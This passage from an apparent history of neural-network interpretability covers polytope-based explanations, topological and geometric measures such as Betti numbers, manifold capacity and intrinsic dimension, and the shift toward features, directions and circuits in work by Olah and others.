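*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) tried to explain a network through the linear map in each region, rather than count the regions. Its method, OpenBox, runs every training example through the network and records which neurons are on. For each new pattern, it multiplies out the weights to get the region's linear classifier and writes down the inequalities that define the region as a polytope. It skips regions that contain no training examples, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

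The output has two parts. The classifier's weights show which pixels count for or against each class within the region, and the inequalities show why an image belongs to that region.

Chu and colleagues tried OpenBox on 20,000 synthetic points in the plane and on two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. One pair was ankle boots and bags, the other coats and pullovers, each with 8,000 training and 6,000 test images. The network for the synthetic points had 22 hidden units and so about four million possible patterns, but the data used only 266. The clothing networks, with ten hidden units by the paper's main description, used 78 patterns for boots and bags and 23 for coats and pullovers. (Another table mentions an eleventh unit in a layer supposed to have eight, so their exact size is uncertain.)

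OpenBox's predictions matched the network's exactly, because OpenBox only rewrites the network's own arithmetic. LIME, which perturbs an input and fits a simple model to the network's responses, gave predictions that differed noticeably from the network's on boots and bags and greatly on coats and pullovers. For about half of the 600 test images sampled from each pair of classes, OpenBox also gave an image and its nearest neighbour the same explanation, because both lay in the same polytope.

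The explanations were easiest to read when the task was easy. For boots and bags, the largest weights fell on the ankle and heel of the boot and on the upper left corner of the bag. For coats and pullovers, Chu and colleagues called the weights "cluttered". After they retrained the network with non-negative and sparse weights, the explanations became readable, emphasising a coat's collar and a pullover's shoulders. Test accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.8% to 86.7%.

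The retrained network, however, had become almost linear. One polytope contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images of coats and pullovers, and its linear classifier labelled 89.4% of them correctly. On the full training set, that classifier alone would be at least about 88% accurate, compared with 84.7% for the group's logistic regression and 89.4% for the whole network. Most of the network's advantage over logistic regression therefore came from a better linear classifier, not from dividing the input space into regions.

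Chu and colleagues also tested OpenBox by intervention. They set the pixels with the largest weights to zero and measured how much the prediction changed. The prediction changed more, and more labels flipped, than when they chose the pixels with LIME. This counts against a strong version of the second explanation, that geometry offered nothing to intervene on, although they intervened only on the image and not inside the network.

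### Why an exact map is not a reusable unit

Each map applies only inside its own polytope. In a network with ten hidden units, thousands of images can share a polytope. In the MNIST experiments in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, the distance from an input to the nearest border was inversely proportional to the number of neurons. If that trend continues in much larger networks, even very similar images will usually lie in different polytopes, and a researcher will have to read about as many maps as there are images.

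Multiplying out the weights also hides the intermediate steps. A map with large weights around the heel doesn't show whether one neuron detects heels or several respond to separate edges that later layers combine. Two networks can arrive at the same product through different intermediate steps. A neuron that detects curves, by contrast, has the same incoming weights for every image, and it is worth naming because later layers can reuse it for wheels as well as faces.

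Neighbouring maps share most of their structure. When an input crosses the border of a single neuron, only one entry of D1 or D2 changes, so the map changes by a rank-one matrix, the product of that neuron's effect on the output and its sensitivity to the input. The natural way to summarise thousands of maps is therefore to list what each neuron contributes, and these are the units that feature researchers were already studying. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed grouping neighbouring polytopes by meaning instead.

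The first explanation of the shift needs a qualification for region theory, because the theory did provide units. People could name parts of some of them, but there were too many units and each covered too little.

### Transformers have no exact regions

Exactness depends on ReLUs or similar piecewise linear functions, and most transformers contain at least three operations that are curved:

- Many use smooth activations such as GELU, which resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner and has no switching point at which one affine map gives way to another.
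- Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. The divisor is a square root of a sum of squares, so it changes continuously with the input.
- Attention adds up information from different words, with weights that themselves depend on the words. With two words, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. This curve has no straight section, and the scores already multiply one word's activations by another's.

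The softmax at the end of an image classifier does not cause this problem, because it preserves the order of the class scores. But later layers compute with the output of the softmax in attention.

If a transformer uses ReLUs, each feedforward block is still exactly piecewise affine as a function of its own input. Freezing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one text makes the rest of the network piecewise affine too. The resulting map matches the original network's output for that text, but there is no surrounding polytope in which it stays exact, so similar inputs are no longer guaranteed to share an explanation.

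Chu and colleagues left smooth activations to future work. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved that a network built from max-affine splines can approximate one with smooth or non-convex operations arbitrarily closely. The regions then belong to the approximation, and their number depends on the accuracy required. For example, reducing the error of a straight-line approximation to a smooth curve by a factor of 100 takes about ten times as many pieces.

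Work on regions continued after 2019, mostly as theory. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes extensions of the average counts to maxout networks, whose units take the largest of several affine functions, and to data on manifolds. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) examines how densely regions are packed. Researchers also still use spline theory to analyse networks, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews it in a study of unusually large activations. This work has not given interpretability researchers a standard way to interpret language models.

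## Measuring the shape of data inside trained networks, 2016 to 2026

A third group of researchers measured the shape of data directly, layer by layer, in trained networks. Olah had reasoned about discs, rings and tori that he chose himself, and region counts described the network rather than its data. Because a data set is a finite list of points rather than a surface, the third group had to estimate shapes from samples.

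### Finding a hole in eight points

Eight points on their own are eight separate pieces with no holes, whatever pattern they form. Persistent homology recovers the pattern by joining points that lie within a chosen distance of each other and recording which pieces and holes last as that distance grows.

Place the eight points evenly around a circle of radius 1. Choose a distance r, join every two points that are at most r apart, and fill in each triangle whose three sides are all present (and each solid with all its edges present). The result is a Vietoris–Rips complex, and its Betti numbers depend on r:

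- Below r = 0.77 nothing is joined, so there are eight pieces and no hole.
- At 0.77 each point joins its two neighbours. The eight pieces become one ring with one hole.
- At 1.41 points two steps apart also join. This adds thin triangles along the ring but leaves the middle open.
- At 1.85 points three steps apart join, and their triangles cover the middle. One piece remains, without a hole.

The hole lasts from 0.77 to 1.85. A gap from uneven sampling usually closes soon after it opens, so analysts treat long-lived holes as part of the underlying shape and short-lived ones as noise.

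### Betti numbers from layer to layer

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) used this method to follow two classes through a network. They credited Olah's 2014 post as their inspiration and went further, arguing that networks classify by changing the topology of the data.

Naitzat and colleagues built three artificial data sets with known Betti numbers. The first had nine discs in the nine holes of a larger disc, the second had nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and the third had nine balls, each inside two nested spheres. They trained networks of four to ten layers and kept only those that classified every training point correctly and got about 0.01% of new points wrong. They measured these networks at every layer. Adding up the paper's list of architectures gives roughly 1,300 successful networks, with at least 30 of each design. The more than 10,000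 experiments mentioned in the paper are homology computations.

One smaller network had three ReLU units per layer and learned to pick out five discs in a square. After the second layer the discs were still five separate pieces. Over the next six layers the number of pieces went 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1. A ReLU layer can reduce the number of pieces by moving part of the data to where all its units are off, which collapses that part to a point.

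In the larger experiments, each class nearly always ended as a single piece without holes. ReLU networks reached this state fastest and tanh networks slowest, with Betti numbers in the tanh networks sometimes rising before they fell. The loops in the interlocked rings lasted longest. When Naitzat and colleagues used fewer layers, the early layers still changed the topology little, and most of the simplification happened in the last ones.

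Naitzat and colleagues explained the difference between activation functions with Olah's homeomorphism theorem, which covers tanh layers but not ReLU ones, and attributed the changes they saw in tanh networks to rounding errors. But leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero, is also one-to-one, and it simplified the data faster than tanh did. Rounding is an unlikely explanation for leaky ReLU, because the function never flattens out. Some of the measured simplification probably comes from the estimation method, which linked each point to its 14 or 35 nearest neighbours and so can count two pieces as one when they have only moved close together. Moving the pieces closer would help a linear classifier just as much as merging them, but it would change only the distances between them and not the topology.

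A test on real data used the MNIST digits, with each image reduced from 784 numbers to 50. Networks with ten layers of ten units were trained to tell zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of the first three Betti numbers for the zeros at the finest of three scales.

| Activation | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 525 | 266 | 156 | 9 |
| Leaky ReLU | 525 | 108 | 10 | 1 |
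| ReLU | 525 | 27 | 1 | 1 |

The order matches the artificial data, but how far the sum falls depends heavily on the scale. At the middle scale it starts at 6, and at the coarsest it is already 1 before the first layer. Nobody knows the true topology of handwritten zeros, so there is no independent way to choose between these readings. Naitzat and colleagues found the same trend in measurements of pulsars, banknotes and faulty motors. On the banknotes, for instance, the ReLU network merged the genuine notes into one piece, while the tanh network left them in two.

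Long computing times limited the researchers to small problems. Training a network on artificial data took at most ten minutes, but computing a single Betti number for a 50-unit layer could take half an hour. They considered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the standard collections of colour photographs, largely out of reach.

The Betti numbers of one of these networks reveal little about what it has learned. They show at which layer the pieces of a class merge, but not which property of the input made them merge. Naitzat and colleagues also found that networks of the same design had similar profiles across training runs. This makes the result more reliable, but it also suggests that the profile mostly reflects the task and the architecture, and would hardly distinguish two networks that had learned different cues. Naitzat and colleagues did not regard this as a shortcoming. They called it "misguided"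 to explain a network by following one picture of a cat, and wanted to study all cat pictures together.

### How many classes a layer can separate

Another measure came from the statistical physics of learning. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky extended an existing theory about separating points to cover manifolds in *Linear readout of object manifolds* (2016), then generalised it to manifolds of any shape in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017).

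Suppose a layer has N neurons and responds to P classes of object, each of which forms a manifold in activation space. A coin toss assigns each class to one of two sides. The manifold capacity is the largest ratio P/N at which some hyperplane through the origin almost always puts every class on its assigned side.

If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2. With two neurons and four points, there are 16 ways to assign the points to two classes, and a line through the origin can achieve 8 of them (provided no two points lie on one line through the origin). Exactly half of the assignments are achievable whenever the number of points, P, is twice the number of neurons, N. As N grows, the achievable fraction falls more sharply from nearly all to nearly none around that ratio.

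At the other extreme, each manifold is a flat sheet of D dimensions that extends forever. A hyperplane that isn't parallel to a sheet cuts through it, so each class uses up D of the N dimensions. The classes then behave like points in the N − PD dimensions that remain. Setting P = 2(N − PD) gives

P/N = 1/(D + 1/2)

A layer of 1,000 neurons could therefore separate about 2,000 points, 49 sheets of 20 dimensions, or 12 sheets of 80 dimensions. Real manifolds are bounded, so their capacity lies between that of points and that of unbounded sheets.

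Chung and colleagues estimated capacity from the anchor points that determine the position of the best separating hyperplane. For any one assignment of classes to the two sides of the hyperplane, each class's manifold contributes at most one anchor point, which lies on the manifold or in the space it encloses. Changing which sides the other classes are on moves this point. The spread of its positions, relative to the distances between classes, defines the manifold's radius, and the number of directions in which they spread defines its dimension. The capacity is close to that of balls with the same radius and dimension.

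Cohen, Chung and colleagues applied this to image classifiers in 2020. The dimension and radius of the object manifolds in AlexNet both fell with depth. In the pixels, real classes were no easier to separate than random groups of the same images, but in the last layers the capacity of real classes was about ten times that of random groups. The deeper network VGG-16 showed a similar pattern and reached a higher capacity. Cohen and colleagues also made smooth manifolds by shifting or shearing single pictures. For the strongest distortions, capacity rose almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the last layer.

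Classes are also harder to divide into two random groups with a hyperplane when the centres of their manifolds lie in similar directions, because the classes then cluster. This correlation between centres decreased across the layers of a trained AlexNet but hardly changed in an untrained one. Individual operations often had opposing effects. ReLUs tended to shrink the manifolds and decorrelate their centres but raise their dimension, whereas pooling lowered radius and dimension but usually raised the correlation.

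Cohen and colleagues then altered the geometry directly. Enlarging the manifolds lowered the capacity, and scattering their centres raised it, especially in early layers. To compare the two main causes of the gain in capacity, changes in radius and dimension, they replaced the manifolds with balls. When the balls had each layer's observed dimension but kept the pixel layer's radius, their capacity was 90% of the true value in early layers and 55% in the last ones. When the balls had each layer's observed radius but kept the pixel layer's dimension, capacity improved little, so most of the gain came from the fall in dimension.

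These were interventions on geometry, which counts against the claim that geometry offered nothing to intervene on. But Cohen and colleagues altered recorded activations and recalculated the capacity. They did not feed the altered activations back into AlexNet to see whether its classifications would change.

Capacity also doesn't show how a network separates particular classes, such as cats and dogs, which is what someone studying that network would most want to know. The labels are random, so the measure averages over every way of dividing the classes. The intermediate steps do contain more specific information. For each division, the anchor points determine a hyperplane, and so a direction in activation space. Someone could examine that direction, or look for images near the anchor point used to separate vases from cabbages, but the calculation keeps only the averages. It also starts from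 classes that the experimenter has chosen, so it can't reveal a distinction that nobody thought to label.

### Intrinsic dimension

In *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters that can describe a data set. A spiral in a thousand-dimensional space, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of one. Intrinsic dimension can be measured without class labels.

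TwoNN, a common estimator of dimension, compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points spread evenly over a D-dimensional surface, the chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 1/2^D, which is one half on a line, one quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Ratios of the second distance to the first that are close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

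In trained networks, the estimated intrinsic dimension was orders of magnitude below the number of units. It rose over the early layers and fell over the later ones, and networks with a lower final value tended to classify new images better. Ansuini and colleagues did not find these patterns in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels. They concluded that networks that generalise transform data into low-dimensional but not necessarily flat manifolds.

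Schulte and Rügamer (2026) pointed out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that most networks consist of layers that stretch distances by no more than some fixed factor. Such a layer can bend a line or collapse it to a point, but it can't turn a line into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension never increases from one layer to the next. Estimates that rise in the early layers therefore don't track the true dimension, even up to a constant error. For language models, the true dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary gives a set of separate points.

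To see what the estimators respond to, researchers ran 10,000 passages of text through three language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, the points moved apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, so their ratios approached 1 and the estimates rose. The resulting curve closely resembled that of the entropy of the variance along the principal directions of activation space, which is high when many directions share the variance. The estimators, which were meant for curved manifolds, may therefore have been measuring how the data spread over straight directions.

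*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* had given a related warning in 2023 that dimension estimates from a finite sample can rise near the input, and that a surface stretched far enough along one axis will seem one-dimensional. In the paper's own artificial data, the estimated dimension fell steadily with depth.

The correlation with accuracy holds despite this criticism, because it doesn't depend on what the estimate measures. The theorem also doesn't affect the dimension that Cohen and colleagues measured, which is the number of directions over which a manifold spreads. A layer can increase that number by bending a line. But under either definition, a single number per layer doesn't let a user identify any property of the input.

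### Comparing networks and brains

Researchers who use these measures can fairly answer that they never set out to explain single decisions. A neuroscientist who records from two animals cannot pair up their neurons and samples only a tiny part of each brain, but can still compare their capacity. Cohen and colleagues found that capacity hardly changed once they used more than several hundred neurons, and that random mixtures of the neurons worked as well as the neurons themselves.

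Capacity directly measures how well a population of neurons keeps its categories apart, in units that have a precise meaning. *A manifold neural population code for space in hippocampal coactivity dynamics* applies it to cells in the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, and treats the recordings from each enclosure an animal explored as a manifold. *Digital twins for understanding mechanisms of learning disabilities* (2024) applies it to networks fitted to individual people, to study how overexcitable neurons might impair learning. The intrinsic dimension of the last layer gives some indication of which network will do better on new images.

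Rotating a whole activation space changes none of these measures. This makes the comparisons possible, but it also means the measures can't indicate which neuron or direction in a network carries a distinction. The lack of meaningful units is an obstacle to interpreting a network, but it didn't hinder the neuroscientists, so they had little reason to give the measures up.

### Linked classes

Topological work has continued. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) treats the neurons themselves as a cloud of points and finds that training with small steps preserves the cloud's topology, while large steps can change it. Yang (2025) wrote in *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks based on topological degree* that the connection between the shape of data and a network's architecture remained unclear.

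*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) is the closest successor to Olah's post, and returned to linked rings. Lim also co-wrote the 2020 paper on Betti numbers. Betti numbers can't detect a link, because two linked rings have the same number of pieces and holes as two separate ones. Ren and Lim instead used the linking number, a whole number that counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. A plane can separate two curves only if their linking number is zero.

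Olah's isotopy argument did not cover ReLUs. Ren and Lim proved that a feedforward network with three units per layer cannot unlink two rings with any activation that only rises or only falls, ReLU included, however many layers it has. The proof checks each operation:

1. An invertible weight matrix can flip the sign of the linking number but not change its size.
2. A singular matrix flattens space, which makes linked curves cross. No later layer can separate points that have merged.
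3. For an activation that never decreases, slide every coordinate gradually from its old value to its new one. Two points that differ in a coordinate keep their order until the slide ends, so the curves can't pass through each other on the way.

A network with narrow layers can still separate linked classes if it can fold space. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, makes this possible. Since |x| = x + 2 ReLU(−x), a ReLU layer with a skip connection can fold one half of an axis onto the other. Attention can produce similar folds, as can GELU, which falls before it rises. Transformers usually have all three, so a narrow layer need not prevent them from separating linked classes.

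Ren and Lim trained networks with three units per layer on two thickened, linked rings, using 30 random starts per design. Plain ReLU networks never exceeded 92.8% accuracy. The best GELU networks reached 100% at depths of 5 to 12, though the average was about 90%, and the best networks with skip connections reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8. The 92.8% ceiling is empirical and partly reflects how hard the networks are to train, since the result of Kim, Min and Park described earlier shows that deep ReLU networks of this width can come arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. At 20 layers the plain networks averaged 50.3%, no better than guessing.

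Ren and Lim acknowledge that their test on photographs is more tentative. They reduced the CIFAR-10 images from 3,072 numbers to three and searched eleven times for linked loops between each pair of the ten classes. Of the 45 pairs, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the searches. Deer and dogs were linked in 91%, frogs and ships in 18%. In networks without skip connections, the best activation that can fold was more accurate than the best one that cannot, by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs and 0.1 on frogs and ships. This advantage disappeared when Ren and Lim added skip connections, as the theory predicts. For birds and deer, the advantage was largest near the detected link, at 6.5 points, but only 31 test images lay that close, so the gap amounts to about two images.

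Loops that interlock in a three-dimensional projection need not be linked in the original space, because closed curves can always be pulled apart in four or more dimensions. The projected links correlated moderately with how often classifiers confuse two classes (r ≈ 0.48), but this could also be because similar-looking animals overlap in any projection.

Cats and dogs were linked in 82% of the searches. Unlike capacity, this result concerns a particular pair of classes, but it describes the photographs before any network has processed them.

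## From topology to directions, 2014 to 2018

Olah's 2014 post relied on networks small enough to draw. Over the next nine months he published two follow-ups about spaces with hundreds of dimensions, which cannot be drawn. By 2017 he was describing networks in terms of neurons and directions instead.

### Flat maps of large spaces

In *Visualizing MNIST* (2014), Olah tried several ways of visualizing the MNIST digits in their 784-dimensional pixel space. Plotting one pixel's brightness against another's separated many zeros from nines but revealed little else. Principal component analysis, which finds the viewing angle that spreads the points out most, worked better, but Olah still found the picture hard to read.

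He then let an algorithm place the points freely on the page. Multidimensional scaling looks for the arrangement that minimises

C = Σ (d*_ij − d_ij)²

where d*_ij is the distance between digits i and j in the original space and d_ij is their distance on the page. The cost rarely reaches zero. Four points can all be 1 apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a tetrahedron, but not in a plane. If they are drawn as a square, the lowest cost comes from sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, so the map shows two distances where there is really only one.

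Another method, t-SNE, is designed to keep each point near its original neighbours and gives much less weight to long distances. It separated the digits well and even arranged the 1s by slant, a property that a person can name, from forward-leaning to backward-leaning. But in one run it split the 0s into two clusters because a group of 6s got stuck between them. Without the labels, a viewer could have mistaken that gap for a real difference among the 0s. Olah concluded that every such method sacrifices some structure to preserve other structure.

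In January 2015, *Visualizing Representations* applied these maps to the insides of networks. In a small MNIST network with 100 hidden units, the digit classes were tangled at the input and much better separated in the hidden layer, as the untangling account predicts. Another network translated English into French by first compressing each English sentence into one vector. More surprisingly, a map of these vectors showed that they clustered mainly by the sentence's first word. Olah suggested that the network might emphasise this word because it was about to produce the first word of the translation, but the map could not test this explanation.

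The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning, so a viewer has to inspect the points in a cluster to learn what they share. Olah made his plots interactive for this reason.

Olah also wanted to compare whole networks. Two networks can represent data in the same way even if some neurons have swapped places or the whole space has rotated. He considered these differences unimportant, so he described each network only by the distances between its data points and used t-SNE to map the networks themselves. This was a step away from topology, which ignores distances, but distances, like manifold capacity, can't single out a direction.

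### Arithmetic with words

*Visualizing Representations* also discussed directions that did have names. Language networks store each word as a vector, usually with a few hundred coordinates. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, had found that differences between these vectors often match differences in meaning or grammar:

v(king) − v(man) + v(woman) ≈ v(queen)

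They answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions by adding and subtracting vectors this way and choosing the word closest to the result. Such tests usually exclude the words in the question from the possible answers. Otherwise, the closest word to "king" − "man" + "woman" is often "king" itself rather than "queen".

Olah took the difference between "man" and "woman" as a gender direction and looked for the words furthest along it. Words at the masculine end related to the military, leadership and sport, and those at the feminine end related to reproduction, romance and healthcare. He cautioned that the result reflects how people use language in the training text, not anything intrinsic to the words.

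A direction gives any new word a score, which is the dot product of the word's vector and the direction. The slant of the 1s in the t-SNE plot was also easy to name, but the pattern applied only to one arrangement of one sample, and standard t-SNE has no formula for placing a new digit.

### Pictures of what a neuron detects

The hidden neurons in an image classifier have no labels. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) refined a method that Erhan and colleagues had introduced in 2009 for finding out what these neurons respond to. The method starts from an image of random noise. Because the network is differentiable, a computer can calculate how changing each pixel would affect a chosen neuron's activation. It then adjusts the pixels to increase that activation and repeats the process, which took 2,560 steps for the published images.

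Without further constraints, optimising an image to activate a neuron produces fine-grained noise that activates it strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted, scaled and rotated the image slightly at every step, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after such changes. They also rescaled the image's spatial frequencies and colours so that fine noise grew more slowly.

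An example from the classifier GoogLeNet shows how a neuron can be mislabelled. The first synthetic image generated for one neuron contained eyes and curved edges, which suggested that it detected the top of a dog's head. The researchers then generated several images together, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, so the neuron seemed to detect fur instead. Photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture looked like dog fur.

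Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement, reported that GoogLeNet's layers detect edges first, then textures, patterns and parts of objects. But some neurons didn't fit a single label, such as one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. This led the researchers to consider combinations of neurons, which they described as vectors in activation space. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black-and-white mosaic. They admitted they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions", or whether any directions were especially meaningful.

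Researchers already disagreed about whether single neurons were more meaningful than random directions. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random directions seemed as meaningful as single neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions were often interpretable, but less often than neurons.

### Scoring neurons against labelled images

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced these impressions with a score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled about 63,000 images in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The score compares where a neuron is active with where a concept appears:

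1. Run all the images through the network and record the neuron's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Divide the area where this overlaps with the concept by the area that either of them covers, adding up both over all images.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. This is a lenient standard, since an overlap of 8% is enough when the neuron and the concept cover equal areas. But a high standard would penalize neurons that detect common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and a neuron is active on only 0.5%, the IoU can't exceed 0.1, even if the neuron fires only on the concept.

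Bau and colleagues used these counts to test whether the neurons' own axes matter. They randomly rotated the activation space of the last convolutional layer in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, then scored the new axes as if they were neurons. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by about 80%.

Rotation doesn't change manifold capacity or intrinsic dimension, so a researcher who used only those measures would have seen no change while most of the nameable units disappeared. This supports the first explanation of the shift, that geometric descriptions gave no meaningful units. It also shows that the rotations Olah had dismissed in 2015 matter a great deal to someone trying to name units.

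The score can only find concepts that somebody has marked in the images, and it doesn't show that the network uses them.

### Concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Been Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) started from the concept instead of the neuron. To study stripes, a user collects striped images and random ones, runs both through the network, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector is the unit vector perpendicular to the separating hyperplane, pointing towards the striped side.

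The next step measures whether moving in that direction would make the network more confident of an answer such as "zebra". Let a be the layer's activations for an image, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for zebra. The sensitivity is the directional derivative

S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

With two neurons, for example, suppose h is close to 3a1 − a2 near this image and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 3 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 1, and moving the activations by 0.01 along v raises the zebra score by about 0.01. The final result is the share of zebra images for which S is positive. A direction learned from meaningless data can also give a high share by chance, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random images and kept only concepts whose share consistently differed from one half.

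They also ran a test with a known answer. They trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of them wrong, printed on the images, then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them. The concept scores closely matched these measurements. People shown saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect an answer, picked the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

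A concept vector can pick up anything its examples have in common. If most of the striped photographs were taken outdoors, the vector may partly represent grass. The derivative also measures only the effect of a very small change to the activations. Researchers later tested larger changes by steering and patching networks.

DiCarlo and Cox had already used a hyperplane to separate Joe's face from Sam's, but they asked whether the shape of the set of all Joe's images allowed that separation. Kim and colleagues asked how one property, such as stripes, affected the network's answer for each image of a zebra. Stripes also occur on tigers and shirts, so the same direction can help explain several classes. Researchers had moved from explaining the shape of a whole class to explaining a single nameable property with a value for every input.

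### The activation atlas

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an article in the online journal Distill, combined images of what neurons detect with estimates of their effect on the output (announced in Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018). For a photograph of a Labrador and a cat, it replaced lists of activations with these images and showed that neurons that detect floppy ears counted in favour of "Labrador retriever". The team also released its software, Lucid, with notebooks that let readers reproduce the images in a browser without installing anything. This ease of use may have given the work an advantage over the geometric programme, regardless of which ideas were better.

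*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* returned to flat maps the following year. Carter (2019) announced it as joint work between Google and OpenAI. Showing neurons one at a time misses how they act together, but there are far too many possible combinations to show. A natural choice, according to the paper, is to study the combinations that real images produce.

"Activation Atlas" ran a million images through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. It laid these vectors out on a plane with an algorithm similar to t-SNE, divided the plane into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualisation to make a picture of each average. Viewers could now see what a cluster contained without inspecting individual points, as the maps of 2015 had required.

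The atlas still showed a layer as a landscape with neighbouring regions, and it had the distortions of any flat map. But it also led to predictions about single images. One patch among the activations that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, the network changed its answer to great white shark.

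### Whether single neurons matter

Not everyone accepted that neurons with clear names were important to the network. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) measured how selective each neuron was for one class with the index

(m1 − m2) / (m1 + m2)

where m1 is its mean activation on its favourite class and m2 its mean activation on all the others. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. They then disabled neurons and measured the loss of accuracy. Selectivity was a poor guide to how much a neuron mattered. Networks that had memorised random labels also depended more on single directions than networks that generalised well, so reliance on individual units looked more like a symptom of bad learning than the key to good learning.

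Morcos and Barrett had ties to neuroscience, where similar doubts about single cells were common. Their paper with Macke, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018), had presented the analysis of representations as a problem shared by neuroscience and machine learning.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues, including Bau, replied the same year in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a neuron's selectivity hardly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing one neuron could severely reduce accuracy on particular classes, and selectivity helped predict which neurons mattered to a given class. Averaging over many classes easily hides this. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points on just one of 1,000 equally common classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points.

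A neuron can also be easy to describe and still score low on the selectivity index. A wheel detector, for example, scores low because it responds to cars, buses and bicycles. The curve detectors in the later circuits work are a similar case. Morcos and colleagues had good evidence against judging neurons by the class they respond to most, but that evidence doesn't rule out features that many classes share.

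### Olah's account in 2025

Olah explained his change of approach in May 2025, in a Hacker News discussion of the essay *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology*. He wrote that he had "tried really hard" to understand networks through topology, and gave his two follow-up posts as examples. He said the topological view had sometimes been useful, but that in a decade of studying networks he had made little progress with it and had been much more successful with directions and circuits.

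Olah's account is first-hand, but he gave it ten years later and had a stake in the outcome. All the successes he linked to were work by him and his collaborators. He was studying neural networks in general during the decade he mentioned, and his topological examples all date from its first year. His comment shows that one able researcher found directions more productive, not that anyone had spent ten years developing topological tools and exhausted them.

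His 2015 complaints about large networks and maps with meaningless axes support part of this account. In 2025 he did not say whether topology had failed him because it had no parts he could name or because it gave him nothing he could change. The 2015 complaints fit the first reason better.

Money probably wasn't the reason for his own move, since Google supported both kinds of work. He wrote both follow-ups as an intern in Google's deep learning group, and by 2018 he was a research scientist there, working on neurons and directions.

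Olah also wrote in the discussion that linear representations "aren't necessarily in tension with the manifold hypothesis". A simple example shows why. Take two perpendicular directions u and w in activation space, and suppose the data produce the activations

a = cos(θ) u + sin(θ) w

As θ varies, a moves around a circle, while u and w stay fixed. The manifold hypothesis concerns which points occur, and the linear representation hypothesis concerns how a network combines properties to produce them. Olah drew a related distinction in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability articles. He argued that most existing methods can adapt with little change if some features have several dimensions, but that researchers will have to go back to basic questions, such as how to interpret a network's weights, if representations are not linear at all.

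## The circuits programme in vision models, 2020 to 2021

The circuits that Olah credited in 2025 with more success than topology first reached a wide audience through *Zoom In*, in March 2020. By then, researchers could picture what a neuron in an image classifier responds to and score it against labelled concepts. They could not yet explain how a network builds such a neuron from earlier ones. Olah and colleagues proposed to find out by reading the weights, and made three claims:

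1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can study both rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks, which they called universality.

Olah and colleagues described their claims as speculative. They meant them both as statements about networks, which could turn out false, and as advice on how to study networks. As a precedent, they cited three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought their approach depended least on universality. If that claim were false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important networks instead of compiling a "periodic table of visual features"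 for all of them.

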